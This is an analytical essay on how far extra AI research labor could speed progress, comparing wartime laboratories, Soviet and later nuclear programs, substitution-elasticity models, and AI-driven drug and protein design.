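The fuze laboratory grew in a similar way. Its fuze already worked about half the time in January 1942, when the laboratory had no more than about 100 people. The next 600 joined as it was adapting the fuze to other guns, checking the factories' output and teaching crews to use the fuze. In October 1942, the factories were making 500 fuzes a day for ships, and the Navy flew a tenth of them back to Virginia for testing.

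Safety work also took a lot of labor. The laboratory required that no more than one shell in a million explode at the gun's muzzle. By the rule of thumb for rare side effects, proving this by firing alone would have taken about three million rounds without an accident. Inspectors instead sampled each day's output of safety switches, spun the samples as fast as a fired shell spins, and X-rayed them. The larger staff still didn't produce a longer-lasting battery for the Navy's main antiaircraft gun until about May 1944.

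OSTI's *Los Alamos*, a Department of Energy history, links the laboratory's constant increase in staff by 1944 to its change from research to large-scale development and testing. According to a story that went around the laboratory, the original plan was to bring in 300 of the best scientists, engineers and technicians, lock them up and tell them to build the bomb.

Edward Wilder, a Navy engineer, repeats that story in a memoir printed with the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory history. He also recalls a failed attempt to add engineers. According to rumor, Eastman, which ran the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge, had blamed a shortage of technical staff for falling behind. The Navy sent 150 new officers with engineering degrees. Some of them resented working in a factory during a war and complained to people they knew in Washington, and the unit broke up in March 1944.

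Wilder was one of about 15 who went on to Los Alamos. He helped make the explosive charges for the plutonium bomb at a plant that ran around the clock, six days a week. He writes that the scientists who had conceived the method underestimated how hard the charges would be to make, so the first buildings were completely inadequate. The extra engineers were useful there, but they also needed a bigger plant.

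Some of the gain at Los Alamos came from bringing scientists together rather than from adding more. David Hawkins, the laboratory's wartime historian, wrote that even the early calculations for the bomb suffered because the people working on them were in different places (reprinted in Los Alamos Science, 1983). AI systems in different places could presumably share results, if the secrecy rules allowed it.

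### Why the wartime record can't isolate labor

Spending and floor space grew along with the staff. According to Gross and Sampat, the OSRD's yearly spending rose 23-fold between its first fiscal year and its third. The Radiation Laboratory began with a contract for $455,000 and by 1945 was spending close to $4 million a month. Its floor space grew from 10,000 square feet to more than 400,000.

Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as many scientists and ten times as much equipment and money, and then produces ten times as much. The extra scientists might account for nearly all of the gain, or equipment might have been so scarce that they would have achieved almost nothing without the added equipment. We can't tell which from the totals alone.

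The fuze laboratory shows how closely staff, space and equipment depended on each other. To make room, it sent its other projects to the National Bureau of Standards. It then moved into a garage in Silver Spring, Maryland, added new buildings and still didn't have enough space. *APL and the VT Fuze* credits much of the laboratory's ability to hire 600 more people to Johns Hopkins University, which agreed in March 1942 to run it for the OSRD and to supply space, equipment and staff.

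Keeping the staff also took political authority. In spring 1944, the head of the draft in Massachusetts demanded 50 men from the Radiation Laboratory. Bush and the OSRD had to intervene to keep them.

The kind of work also changed. A physicist who joined in 1940 might help build the country's first microwave radar, while one who joined in 1944 might spend months fixing radar sets at an English airfield. Comparing discoveries per person would make the second physicist look less productive, even if the military needed the repairs more. A fair test would compare two laboratories with the same task, equipment, money and authority but different numbers of scientists, and no wartime agency ran such a test.

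The country also got the extra scientists by taking them away from other subjects. By 1945 the Radiation Laboratory had people from 69 academic institutions. Gross and Sampat count disruption of ordinary research among the main tradeoffs in a crisis, and quote Conant's observation that "further advances in pure science for the most part were suspended." AI labor would have an advantage here, since adding it to one project wouldn't take physicists away from universities.

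### Diminishing returns and Brooks's law

Economists often assume that output rises more slowly than the number of researchers. A simple version is:

output = (number of researchers)^0.5

If research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers (an exponent of 0.5), doubling the researchers multiplies output by 1.41, and a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times as much. On this assumption, the fuze laboratory's growth from 100 to 700 people would have raised its output by a factor of 2.6. The exponent is only an illustration, and the wartime figures can't confirm it.

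Duplicated effort is one reason for diminishing returns. If two teams look for a tougher glass for the fuze, they may both find the same one. Funding both can still be worthwhile in case one fails, but it doesn't double the number of discoveries.

Newcomers also take up other people's time. Brooks's law, stated by the computer scientist Fred Brooks in the 1970s, holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need training, and more people have to keep each other informed. Doubling a group from 10 people to 20 raises the number of pairs who may need to communicate from 45 to 190.

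Whether the time lost to training newcomers matters depends on how much work is left. In an invented example, ten engineers join a team of ten. For two months the newcomers produce nothing, and training them takes half of the original team's time. After that, all 20 work at full speed.

| Work left | Time with 10 people | Time after adding 10 more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 person-months | 2 months | 2.5 months |
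| 60 person-months | 6 months | 4.5 months |

The newcomers delay the nearly finished project by two weeks but save a month and a half on the longer one. The wartime laboratories did most of their early hiring with years of work ahead, so they could more easily make up the time spent on training.

Talent is a third limit. The OSRD listed possible contractors in each field and favored the strongest. If a program hires the best people first, later recruits will tend to be less able, and average output per person will fall even if no one duplicates work.

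AI labor might avoid much of this. A new copy of an AI system starts with all the knowledge and ability the original had when it was copied. Nobody could copy Fermi in 1943, so the wartime record may underestimate what better thinking could do. But a thousand copies of one system may all have the same idea or make the same mistake, which would make duplication worse than it is among a thousand different people.

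### How well thinking can replace experiments

The equations so far leave out equipment. When researchers do more thinking but run the same number of experiments, the gain depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which is called the elasticity of substitution.

If experiments become 10 percent more expensive relative to thinking, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will raise its ratio of thinking to experiments by about 5 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, or about 10 percent if it is 1. A higher elasticity means the laboratory can switch more easily. Economists can estimate the elasticity from how businesses respond to such price changes.

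If thinking and experiments start out equally important, and we call today's amount of each 1, the standard formula is:

progress = (½ × thinking^ρ + ½ × experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. A hundred times as much thinking gives 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98 times the progress, and unlimited thinking at most doubles progress. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of thinking and experiments, so a hundredfold rise in thinking gives tenfold progress.

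| Elasticity | Progress with 100 times the thinking | Progress with 900 times the thinking | Limit with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 3.9 times | 4.8 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 30 times | none |

Much of the dispute about AI is over which row is right. Jones's model of research budgets uses an elasticity of 0.5. The research organization Epoch AI has cited an estimate of about 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion* (2025), a reply to Epoch that he describes as quickly written, Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1 for AI research, where the experiments run on computers.

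Several of Davidson's arguments could apply to any kind of research. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases in which the ratio of labor to capital changes by about a factor of two, so applying their figures to a hundredfold change is a guess. Most of the studies also cover short periods. If a factory suddenly gets twice as many workers, the workers will get in each other's way at first, but over time the owners can rearrange the work to use them better. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might work out how to do this in days or weeks. That seems possible for software, but the Army couldn't have rearranged Y-12 in a week.

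He also points out that the estimates cover only the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its typical one. Their median answer was six times faster. This is only a guess by a few people about their own field, but it suggests that estimates based only on the number of workers leave out something important.

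Davidson's other arguments depend on features of AI research. A more efficient program lets a company run more experiments on the same computers. Researchers can try an idea on a small model first, or stop an experiment early if it's going badly. Davidson says a washing-machine factory has no clear equivalent of a smaller-scale experiment. If he is right, the lower manufacturing estimates may be a better guide to building reactors or vaccine plants than to AI research.

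Davidson also argues that the low estimates of the elasticity imply an implausibly low limit on progress. He finds a limit below ten times hard to believe, so he rules out an elasticity below about 0.77. This argument is weaker because skeptics dispute the limit itself and can simply accept a low one. His view of the limit comes from talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant thinking. He still allows that skeptics may well be right, giving only a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI systems could, within a year and without more hardware, improve their own software enough to match at least a 100,000-fold increase in the computing used for training.

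### Where thinking was scarce to begin with

The formula also needs a starting point. A reader commenting on Davidson's essay imagines a world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than other people. If Bob assumed that thinking and computing were equally important and used a low elasticity, he would conclude that billions of brilliant colleagues could make progress only a few times faster. Real AI companies obviously outpace him by much more than that. His mistake is to treat the two inputs as balanced when he has an enormous shortage of thinking.

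The value of adding scientists to the wartime programs also depended on what each program was short of. In November 1940, the Radiation Laboratory had working magnetrons on order but only about 20 scientists, none of whom had ever built a microwave radar, so more good physicists were worth a great deal. In early 1945, Los Alamos had plenty of physicists but almost no plutonium, so another hundred theorists would hardly have changed the date of the first test. A single elasticity can't describe both cases unless we also account for these shortages.

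### What AI companies can tell us

AI companies may be the nearest present-day test, because they have skilled researchers, large budgets and systems that can already do some of their work. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at such companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee. The company would have 900 times as much thinking, while its computing power kept growing at the usual rate.

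The five researchers guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster. In the formula above, 900 times as much thinking gives a twofold gain if the elasticity is 0.5 and a twentyfold gain if it is about 0.93, so their guesses cover nearly the whole range in dispute. Five people chosen through the interviewers' contacts can't settle the dispute, and AI systems have improved a great deal since they answered.

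Most of them expected the main limit to be the time needed to run experiments. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computers. They disagreed more about how much value better thinking could add to each experiment. One thought that a small share of experiments produces most of the value, so choosing better ones could help a lot. Another replied that many people already choose well, and that random variation in results limits how much better anyone could do.

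Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon* takes the skeptical side. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who thought the program might go five times faster with ten times as much computing. Taken literally, and assuming an elasticity of 1, this remark gives computing an exponent of 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5, and leaves 0.3 for thinking. A hundred times as much thinking would then make progress about four times as fast. The remark was offhand, but it illustrates that even with an elasticity of 1, extra thinking helps less if experiments matter more.

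The magazine also notes that AI researchers would have to run on chips the company could otherwise use for experiments. It guesses that companies spend about 60 percent of their computing on customers, 30 percent on training the next model and only 10 percent on experiments. If an AI researcher's ideas are no better than a person's, the company might do best to run no copies of it.

Davidson has some historical evidence for the opposite view. Over the past decade, the computing needed for the largest training runs has grown much faster than the world's total supply. Companies can therefore run fewer experiments near that size than before, yet he sees no sign that software improvements have slowed. Presumably they are learning a lot from small experiments. But Forethought's interviewees warned that small experiments can mislead. One method of training models on human feedback works on large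 models but may not improve small ones, so a company that tested it only on a small model might have dropped it.

Builders of physical things have the same problem, and their small experiments are harder to set up. The X-10 pilot reactor took about nine months to build and gave at most a faint sign of the xenon problem at Hanford. An AI company can often start a small test within hours of writing the code, and a second one as soon as it sees the result.

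Making a medical experiment smaller can make it slower. A vaccine trial with half as many volunteers takes about twice as long to collect the same number of infections, whereas a test on a small AI model usually finishes sooner than one on a large model. AI labor could design both kinds of experiment better, but a method that saves time in software may be useless in a trial.

One interviewed researcher suggested that, in fields such as robotics and fusion, the best use of abundant thinking might be to design laboratories that return physical results much faster. The fuze program's two-day cycle of redesign and firing was something like this. A comparable laboratory for reactors or medicines would be much harder to build, and it would have to exist before the extra thinking could help.

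## What later nuclear programs gained from spies and from knowing it could be done

In June 1945, a month before the first American test, Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviets first tested a bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after Joseph Stalin ordered an all-out effort. The Americans, who had no earlier program to copy, had needed about three and a half years.

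The countries that built the bomb later provide a natural experiment, a comparison that nobody planned but that history happens to offer. They received for nothing much of what a brilliant adviser could have told the Manhattan Project in 1942. If a lack of answers had been the main thing holding the Americans up, the followers should have been several times faster. But no later country has built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project, according to the historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

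### What reached Moscow

In October 1941, Vannevar Bush briefed President Roosevelt on a British report that an atomic bomb was feasible, and Roosevelt told him to go ahead. The same month, a Soviet agent in London got the report to Moscow, where nobody acted on it. The historian David Holloway says this was because the German army was advancing on the city and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the information was a trap (*David Holloway’s Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018).

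Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it. By early 1945 it had perhaps a thousand people, and they were able to use what the spies sent. Two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had worked out before the German invasion that a bomb would need kilograms of fissile material rather than tons.

The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, one of the American methods for enriching uranium, and that August he moved to Los Alamos. He gave Moscow data from both places, and also reported the problem with reactor-made plutonium that had forced Los Alamos to change course in July 1944. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure and could not have found the problem themselves until years later.

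Kurchatov wrote that espionage had allowed his project "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem," according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). He couldn't tell most of his colleagues where the information came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings, and they did the work independently. His suggestions earned him a reputation for extraordinary intuition.

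Khariton, who ran the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, did see some of the intelligence. He and Kurchatov decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, Khariton's team still had to check everything because they couldn't be sure Fuchs's description was reliable. The checking must have used up some of the time the spies had saved. People who get a design from an AI system would face the same problem until they had good reason to trust it.

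### The Soviet schedule and the American one

On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the decree that turned Kurchatov's research into a crash program. The table compares it with the American program, which is counted from December 1941.

| Stage | United States (months) | Soviet Union (months) |
|---|---|---|
| From the decision to the first small reactor | 12 | 16 |
| To the first production reactor | 22 | 18 |
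| To the first test | 9.5 | 14 |
| Total | 43.5 | 48 |

The United States and the Soviet Union each took about 32 months to go from running a small reactor to testing a bomb. The Soviets built their production reactor four months faster than the Americans had, but lost that advantage before the test. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, mentions problems starting up the reactor, which presumably caused some of the delay.

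The first 16 months were slow mainly because the Soviets lacked uranium. Kurchatov had been designing the small reactor since 1943, but it needed far more uranium than he could get. In August 1945, the Soviet government didn't know where it would get the uranium. Gordin writes that the Americans and their partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known supply, and that the shortage significantly slowed the Soviet project.

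Soviet scientists searching Germany in 1945 found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Neustadt. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said this find saved a year in building the small reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large uranium deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. More than 600,000 people were involved in the Soviet program in 1951, according to official figures that Holloway gave the Atomic Heritage Foundation. About half were mining or looking for uranium, and more than 200,000 others worked in construction. About 100,000 worked at the weapons laboratory and the plants that made fissile material.

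Kurchatov originally promised bombs in 1947, about two years after the decree. The work took twice that long, even though he knew more than anyone else in the country about what the Americans had done.

American forecasters made the opposite mistake. In November 1945, General Groves told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if they worked in complete secrecy. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years. Gordin argues that Groves was right that shortages of uranium and industry would slow the Soviets most, but hadn't expected Stalin to force a ruined economy to work on the bomb. Prisoners mined uranium and constructed the building for the production reactor. Gordin adds that state terror could speed up everything except the physics. If so, the spies supplied what Stalin couldn't get by force, and the optimists have a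 better case than the schedule alone suggests.

### Estimates of the time saved

To measure what the spies contributed, we need to compare the Soviet program with how it would have gone without them. Comparing it with the richer United States can't isolate their effect. Published estimates of the time they saved are all fairly close to one another.

| Source | Estimate | Gain in speed over a program without spies |
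|---|---|---|
| US congressional staff, 1951 | At least 18 months saved | At least 1.4 times |
| Physics Today | A year or two saved by Fuchs | 1.25 to 1.5 times |
| Carnegie Quarterly | A Soviet bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage | 1.3 to 1.8 times |

The last column divides the time the program would have taken without spies by the time it actually took. If the spies saved 18 months, the program would have taken 66 months without them instead of 48, and 66 ÷ 48 is about 1.4. The 18-month estimate comes from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951). The committee's staff could describe what the spies had known but had little information about what Soviet scientists did with it. Physics Today's *Klaus Fuchs*, a short biography, gives its estimate without a supporting calculation. The range in Carnegie Quarterly probably deserves the most weight because the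 article was reporting on Holloway's book, and Holloway had access to Soviet archives and participants.

Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can reliably estimate the time saved, because the Soviets redid all the work independently. In a reply to a reader, he says the spies also sent some information on producing fissile material, but the Soviets had to figure out most of that themselves.

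Even the highest of these estimates is far below the tenfold gain that Amodei expects in biology. But the spies could pass on only what the Americans and British had learned, while a very capable AI system might find a new, cheaper way to make the material. The Soviet record is therefore a better test of what a program gains from getting existing answers early than of what it would gain from better answers.

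### Possibility, route and method

A country with a later nuclear program can learn that a bomb is possible, which route leads to one, or how to carry out the work. Each kind of information helps at a different stage of the program.

| What a country learns | What it can shorten | The Soviet experience |
|---|---|---|
| That a bomb is possible | The delay before the government commits itself | Moscow had the British report in 1941, but Stalin waited until after Hiroshima to start a crash program |
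| Which route works | Research and construction on routes that fail | Kurchatov followed the American choices but still pursued both uranium and plutonium |
| How to carry it out | Calculation, design and some trial and error | Khariton's team copied a design but checked it, and the plants still had trouble starting up |

A schedule that starts with the decision to build leaves out the time saved by knowing that a bomb is possible. American scientists and officials took three years to get from the discovery of fission to an all-out effort. In principle, the British report could have spared the Soviets most of that time. The war explains a lot of their delay, but Beria could also doubt a report much more easily than a destroyed city. An untested AI prediction might be as easy to doubt as the British report was.

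After the war, some scientists argued that the bomb's only real secret was that it worked, and that the Americans had revealed this at Hiroshima. Wellerstein sees some truth both in this view and in the opposing view of generals like Groves, who thought industrial know-how would be slow and difficult to reinvent. The Soviets started their crash program almost as soon as they had proof that the bomb worked, but they then needed four years to build the industry.

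Knowing which process works best can save a later program a great deal of money. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy noted that gaseous diffusion had turned out to be far superior to the other two American processes for enriching uranium. A program that knew this could avoid paying to develop the other two. The saving in time is less certain, because the Americans had tried the processes in parallel.

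The Soviets learned the theory of enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion from Fuchs, who had complete access to the American research on it. The committee thought he knew much less about making plutonium, though two other spies may have supplied some of what he didn't know. Yet the Soviets produced enough plutonium for a bomb in 1949 and had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If the quality of their information had determined how fast they progressed, the uranium route should have been ready first.

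Stolen information could also be misleading. According to The New York Review of Books, this was true of the early American ideas about the hydrogen bomb that Fuchs passed on in 1948. Soviet leaders gave them to a group under Zeldovich but not to another under the physicist Igor Tamm. Tamm's group checked Zeldovich's calculations and concluded that his design wouldn't work. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, then proposed a different design, which the Soviets tested in August 1953. Here Sakharov's design did more for the program than the spies had. It probably mattered more than it would have in 1945 because the Soviet Union now had reactors, plants and experienced staff.

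Written instructions are least useful for practical skills. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that thousands of people already knew the bomb's size and shape, which he considered relatively unimportant. He worried more about "people who know all about the bomb," according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). Someone who has done the work can notice mistakes in other people's plans and answer questions that a stolen document doesn't cover.

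### How small a share the design was

In 1964, managers at California's Livermore Laboratory wanted to know whether a country with no access to secrets could design a nuclear bomb. They gave the problem to two physicists with new doctorates, and a third joined later. The group could use only unclassified sources and the laboratory's computers. Livermore called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb.

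The physicists finished in early 1967, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory judged the design credible. They also estimated the cost of producing the plutonium, and the censors did not remove those figures from their report, according to the National Security Archive (2025). A typical reactor and processing complex would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. If it had 300 employees, they would work as many hours in about four days as the physicists spent on the whole design.

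This makes the design a tiny share of the labor, but not necessarily of the time a program takes. The experiment lasted three years, nearly as long as the Manhattan Project, because so few people worked on it. A real program would design the bomb while building the plants, so the design would delay the bomb only if it took longer than making the plutonium.

Unlike the wartime scientists, the physicists also knew that a bomb could work and had two decades of published research to draw on. Livermore's supervisors communicated with them only in writing, so that an expert's facial expression couldn't give anything away. That precaution suggests that a hint about the right direction can help a designer a great deal. But nobody built the device, so the experiment gives no evidence about the practical problems of making one.

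### Why Britain, France and China took longer

Dates for the decision to build a bomb are partly a matter of judgment. The table uses the ones that historians commonly give.

| Country | Decision | First test | Years | Help it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 1941 | July 1945 | 3.6 | British research and scientists |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4.0 | Spies, the published American account and captured German uranium |
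| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5.8 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5.1 | Published research and some scientists from the wartime project in Canada |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9.8 | Soviet training and equipment, until the Soviets withdrew in 1960 |

The French start date is the most doubtful, because French governments moved toward a bomb in steps. France took less than two years to test a bomb after the formal order for a test in 1958, but it already had reactors making plutonium when the order was given.

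British scientists knew more about the American work than Soviet physicists could learn from documents. Some had helped design the first bombs and could explain their experience to colleagues at home. Britain still took almost two years longer than the Soviet Union. It was short of money after the war, and its government gave the bomb far lower priority than Stalin did. The Soviet system could "mobilize resources on a massive scale," as Holloway puts it in a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews.

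France was not fighting a war that a bomb would have helped it win, so it had less reason to hurry. China had the weakest industry of the five and lost its main source of technical help halfway through. The value of information can't be read directly from the table, because most followers had more answers than the Americans but less money, industry or urgency. China might have taken much longer than ten years without Soviet help. But even with the main scientific questions settled, each country had to find uranium, build its own plants and train people to run them.

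## Whether better prediction can replace trials and spare plants

In 1942 nobody knew which routes to fissile material would work, so the Manhattan Project built several kinds of plant. Later nuclear powers knew which routes worked because the Americans had already tried them. An AI system that could predict the results well enough might have let the project skip some of its plants.

### What a good forecast is worth

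Five independent routes, each with a 40 percent chance of success, give about a 92 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If each route had an 80 percent chance, the program could drop three of them and still have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.2²) of at least one success.

A forecaster can help a program choose between routes but can't make any route more likely to work. Suppose that 40 of 100 possible routes would work, and that an AI adviser judges each route correctly 80 percent of the time. The adviser would approve 32 of the good routes and, by mistake, 12 of the bad ones, so 73 percent of the approved routes would work. If the program built plants for two approved routes, the chance that at least one worked would be about 93 percent. Without the adviser, it would need five plants for about the same chance. This assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent, which they may not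 be if the same system judges both routes.

Because the routes were running side by side, the saving would be mostly in money rather than time.

Probably no one could have been right 80 percent of the time, either. The British committee of 1941 dismissed two of the routes that later supplied bombs. A better analyst might have avoided that mistake, but would still have needed measurements to judge how serious the plutonium-240 problem was. A confident forecast can also be dangerous if it leads people to cut safety margins, such as the spare fuel tubes that rescued the B reactor.

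### Fewer rounds of the same length

A project that needs *k* rounds of experiments, each taking time *t*, takes *k* × *t*. Better prediction lowers *k*, because designers who guess well need fewer tries, but it doesn't change *t*. If each round has the same chance of success, the average number of rounds is 1 divided by that chance.

| Chance of success per round | Average rounds | Total if a round takes 2 days | Total if a round takes 6 months | Total if a round takes 3 years |
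|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 | 5 days | 15 months | 7.5 years |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2.5 days | 7.5 months | 3.75 years |
| 100% | 1 | 2 days | 6 months | 3 years |

A test cycle for the proximity fuze took two days, while a large drug trial realistically takes three years. The same improvement in prediction would therefore save a few days of fuze testing but almost four years of drug trials.

Even perfect prediction can't reduce testing below one round if a final test is required. Moderna had already reached that minimum in 2020, when its first design worked thanks to earlier research on the spike protein. Prediction could have eliminated the remaining round only if regulators had accepted it in place of the trial.

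### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The strongest historical case of computation replacing tests comes from the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992 but has kept its weapons in service. The laboratories have since used simulations on some of the world's fastest computers to help judge whether the weapons still work.

The simulations rely on data from more than a thousand earlier tests. Scientists can check a program by comparing its output with the results of an old explosion, and correct it if the two don't match. They also needed new measurements, so the government paid for new experimental facilities. At Los Alamos, powerful X-ray machines photograph mock weapons as they implode. At Livermore, a giant laser called the National Ignition Facility squeezes tiny capsules of fuel until the atoms fuse.

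The laboratories also had a relatively easy question to answer, because they mostly needed to know whether designs that had passed real tests would keep working as parts aged or were replaced. Simulation is much more reliable for that than for a design nobody has tried.

The Livermore laser shows how much harder it can be to predict results for a new problem. When it opened in 2009, simulations had suggested that the fuel could soon release more energy than the laser put in. The first campaign ended in 2012 without success. Livermore reached the goal in December 2022, after ten more years of experiments and corrections to the models.

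None of the crash programs had a comparable record to draw on. Los Alamos had no earlier nuclear explosions to check its calculations against, and in 2020 nobody had measured what level of antibodies protected people against COVID-19.

### An AI-designed drug in trials

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, offers a more direct test of whether better prediction can replace trials. The disease scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three or four years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule.

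*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked. One AI system combined data from patients' tissue with published research and ranked the proteins a drug might act on. TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had studied as a target for this disease, ranked first. A second system generated molecules that might block it, and chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early molecules bound tightly to TNIK, but they barely dissolved, and liver tests suggested that the body would break them down too fast. Fixing these problems took further laboratory work.

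Insilico got from choosing a target to naming a candidate drug in about 18 months, though this figure is self-reported, according to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*. The usual time is also uncertain. *AI Meets IPF*, an article by Insilico's own scientists, gives an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years, while *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives 3 to 5 years. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite at least 5 to 6 years. Depending on which estimate is used, Insilico completed this step 1.7 to 4 times as fast as usual.

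Insilico named its candidate drug in early 2021 and gave it to the first patient in its final trial more than five years later, in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start, "under favorable conditions," according to Insilico Medicine (2026).

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| From the choice of target to a candidate drug | 1.5 |
| To the first patient in the final trial | 5.5 |
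| To approval, if all goes well | 3 to 4 |
| Total | 10 to 11 |

If the first stage had taken the usual 2.5 to 6 years, the whole project would have taken roughly 11.5 to 15 years, so AI made it about 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI had produced the candidate instantly, patients would still have waited about nine years.

Part of that wait is hard to avoid. The final trial will follow 320 patients at 47 centers in China for 52 weeks each, because the researchers want to measure how much lung capacity patients lose in a year. But the two earlier stages were small. The first checked safety in 78 healthy people, and the second gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks. Most of the five and a half years must have gone to other work, such as animal studies, preparation, recruitment, analysis and decisions about what to do next. A crash program could probably have cut much of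 that time.

### What the patient results show

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the 12-week trial. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. The 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air than at the start, with a 95 percent interval from 10.9 to 185.9 ml. The 17 patients on the placebo could breathe out an average of 20.3 ml less, with an interval for the change from −116.1 to 75.6 ml.

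This is encouraging for a disease in which patients normally get steadily worse, but the groups were tiny. They differed by about 119 ml, and a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range for the true difference from slightly below zero to about 250 ml, so chance could explain the result. The review that warned about the 18 months calls the 98.4 ml a significant improvement over the placebo, but that figure is the change from the patients' own starting level. Quality-of-life results were "largely inconclusive," according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

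One drug can't show whether AI-discovered drugs succeed more often than others. Jayatunga and colleagues found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs passed phase I, the early safety trials, well above the industry's past average. About 40 percent passed phase II, which looks for signs that a drug helps patients. That is close to the usual rate, and few of the drugs had got that far.

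Suppose, using round figures for the industry, that 50 percent of drugs pass phase I, 30 percent of those pass phase II, 60 percent of those pass phase III and 90 percent of those pass the final review. About 8 percent of the drugs that enter trials then reach patients. If the phase I rate rose to 85 percent and the other rates stayed the same, about 14 percent would reach patients. Companies would avoid many wasted trials, but each trial would take as long as before.

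The pattern makes sense if AI has become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but not yet at identifying which targets matter in a disease. Chemists have tested huge numbers of molecules, so data on what makes one safe are plentiful. Data on whether blocking a particular protein helps patients are much scarcer, because they come mainly from trials.

### Proteins, and a search through DNA

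In protein design, prediction has already cut the number of tries needed. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that 22 to 35 percent of the proteins its Claude models designed stuck to their intended target, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. They succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic published the results itself, but two outside laboratories did the testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

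At the typical success rate, a laboratory has to test 19 to 29 designs to have a 95 percent chance of finding one that sticks. At Claude's rate, it has to test 7 to 13. Because laboratories usually test such designs together in one batch, testing fewer saves materials and work more than time. It saves months only if a failed batch would have meant starting again.

Software can also make errors that only an experiment reveals. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, cites a study in which AlphaFold 3, a newer version of the protein-prediction system, wrongly passed a substantial share of designs that then failed in the laboratory. Ding expects checking ideas to become the main bottleneck as they become easier to generate.

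In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery in basic biology. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study, work that would have taken an expert weeks or months. One agent found a string of short repeats next to an enzyme gene and a second, unfamiliar gene, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR.

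Scientists already knew of the enzyme. Anthropic told reporters that Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the wider system around it (The Indian Express, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and other researchers had not yet reviewed the results. Nobody knows what the system does, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

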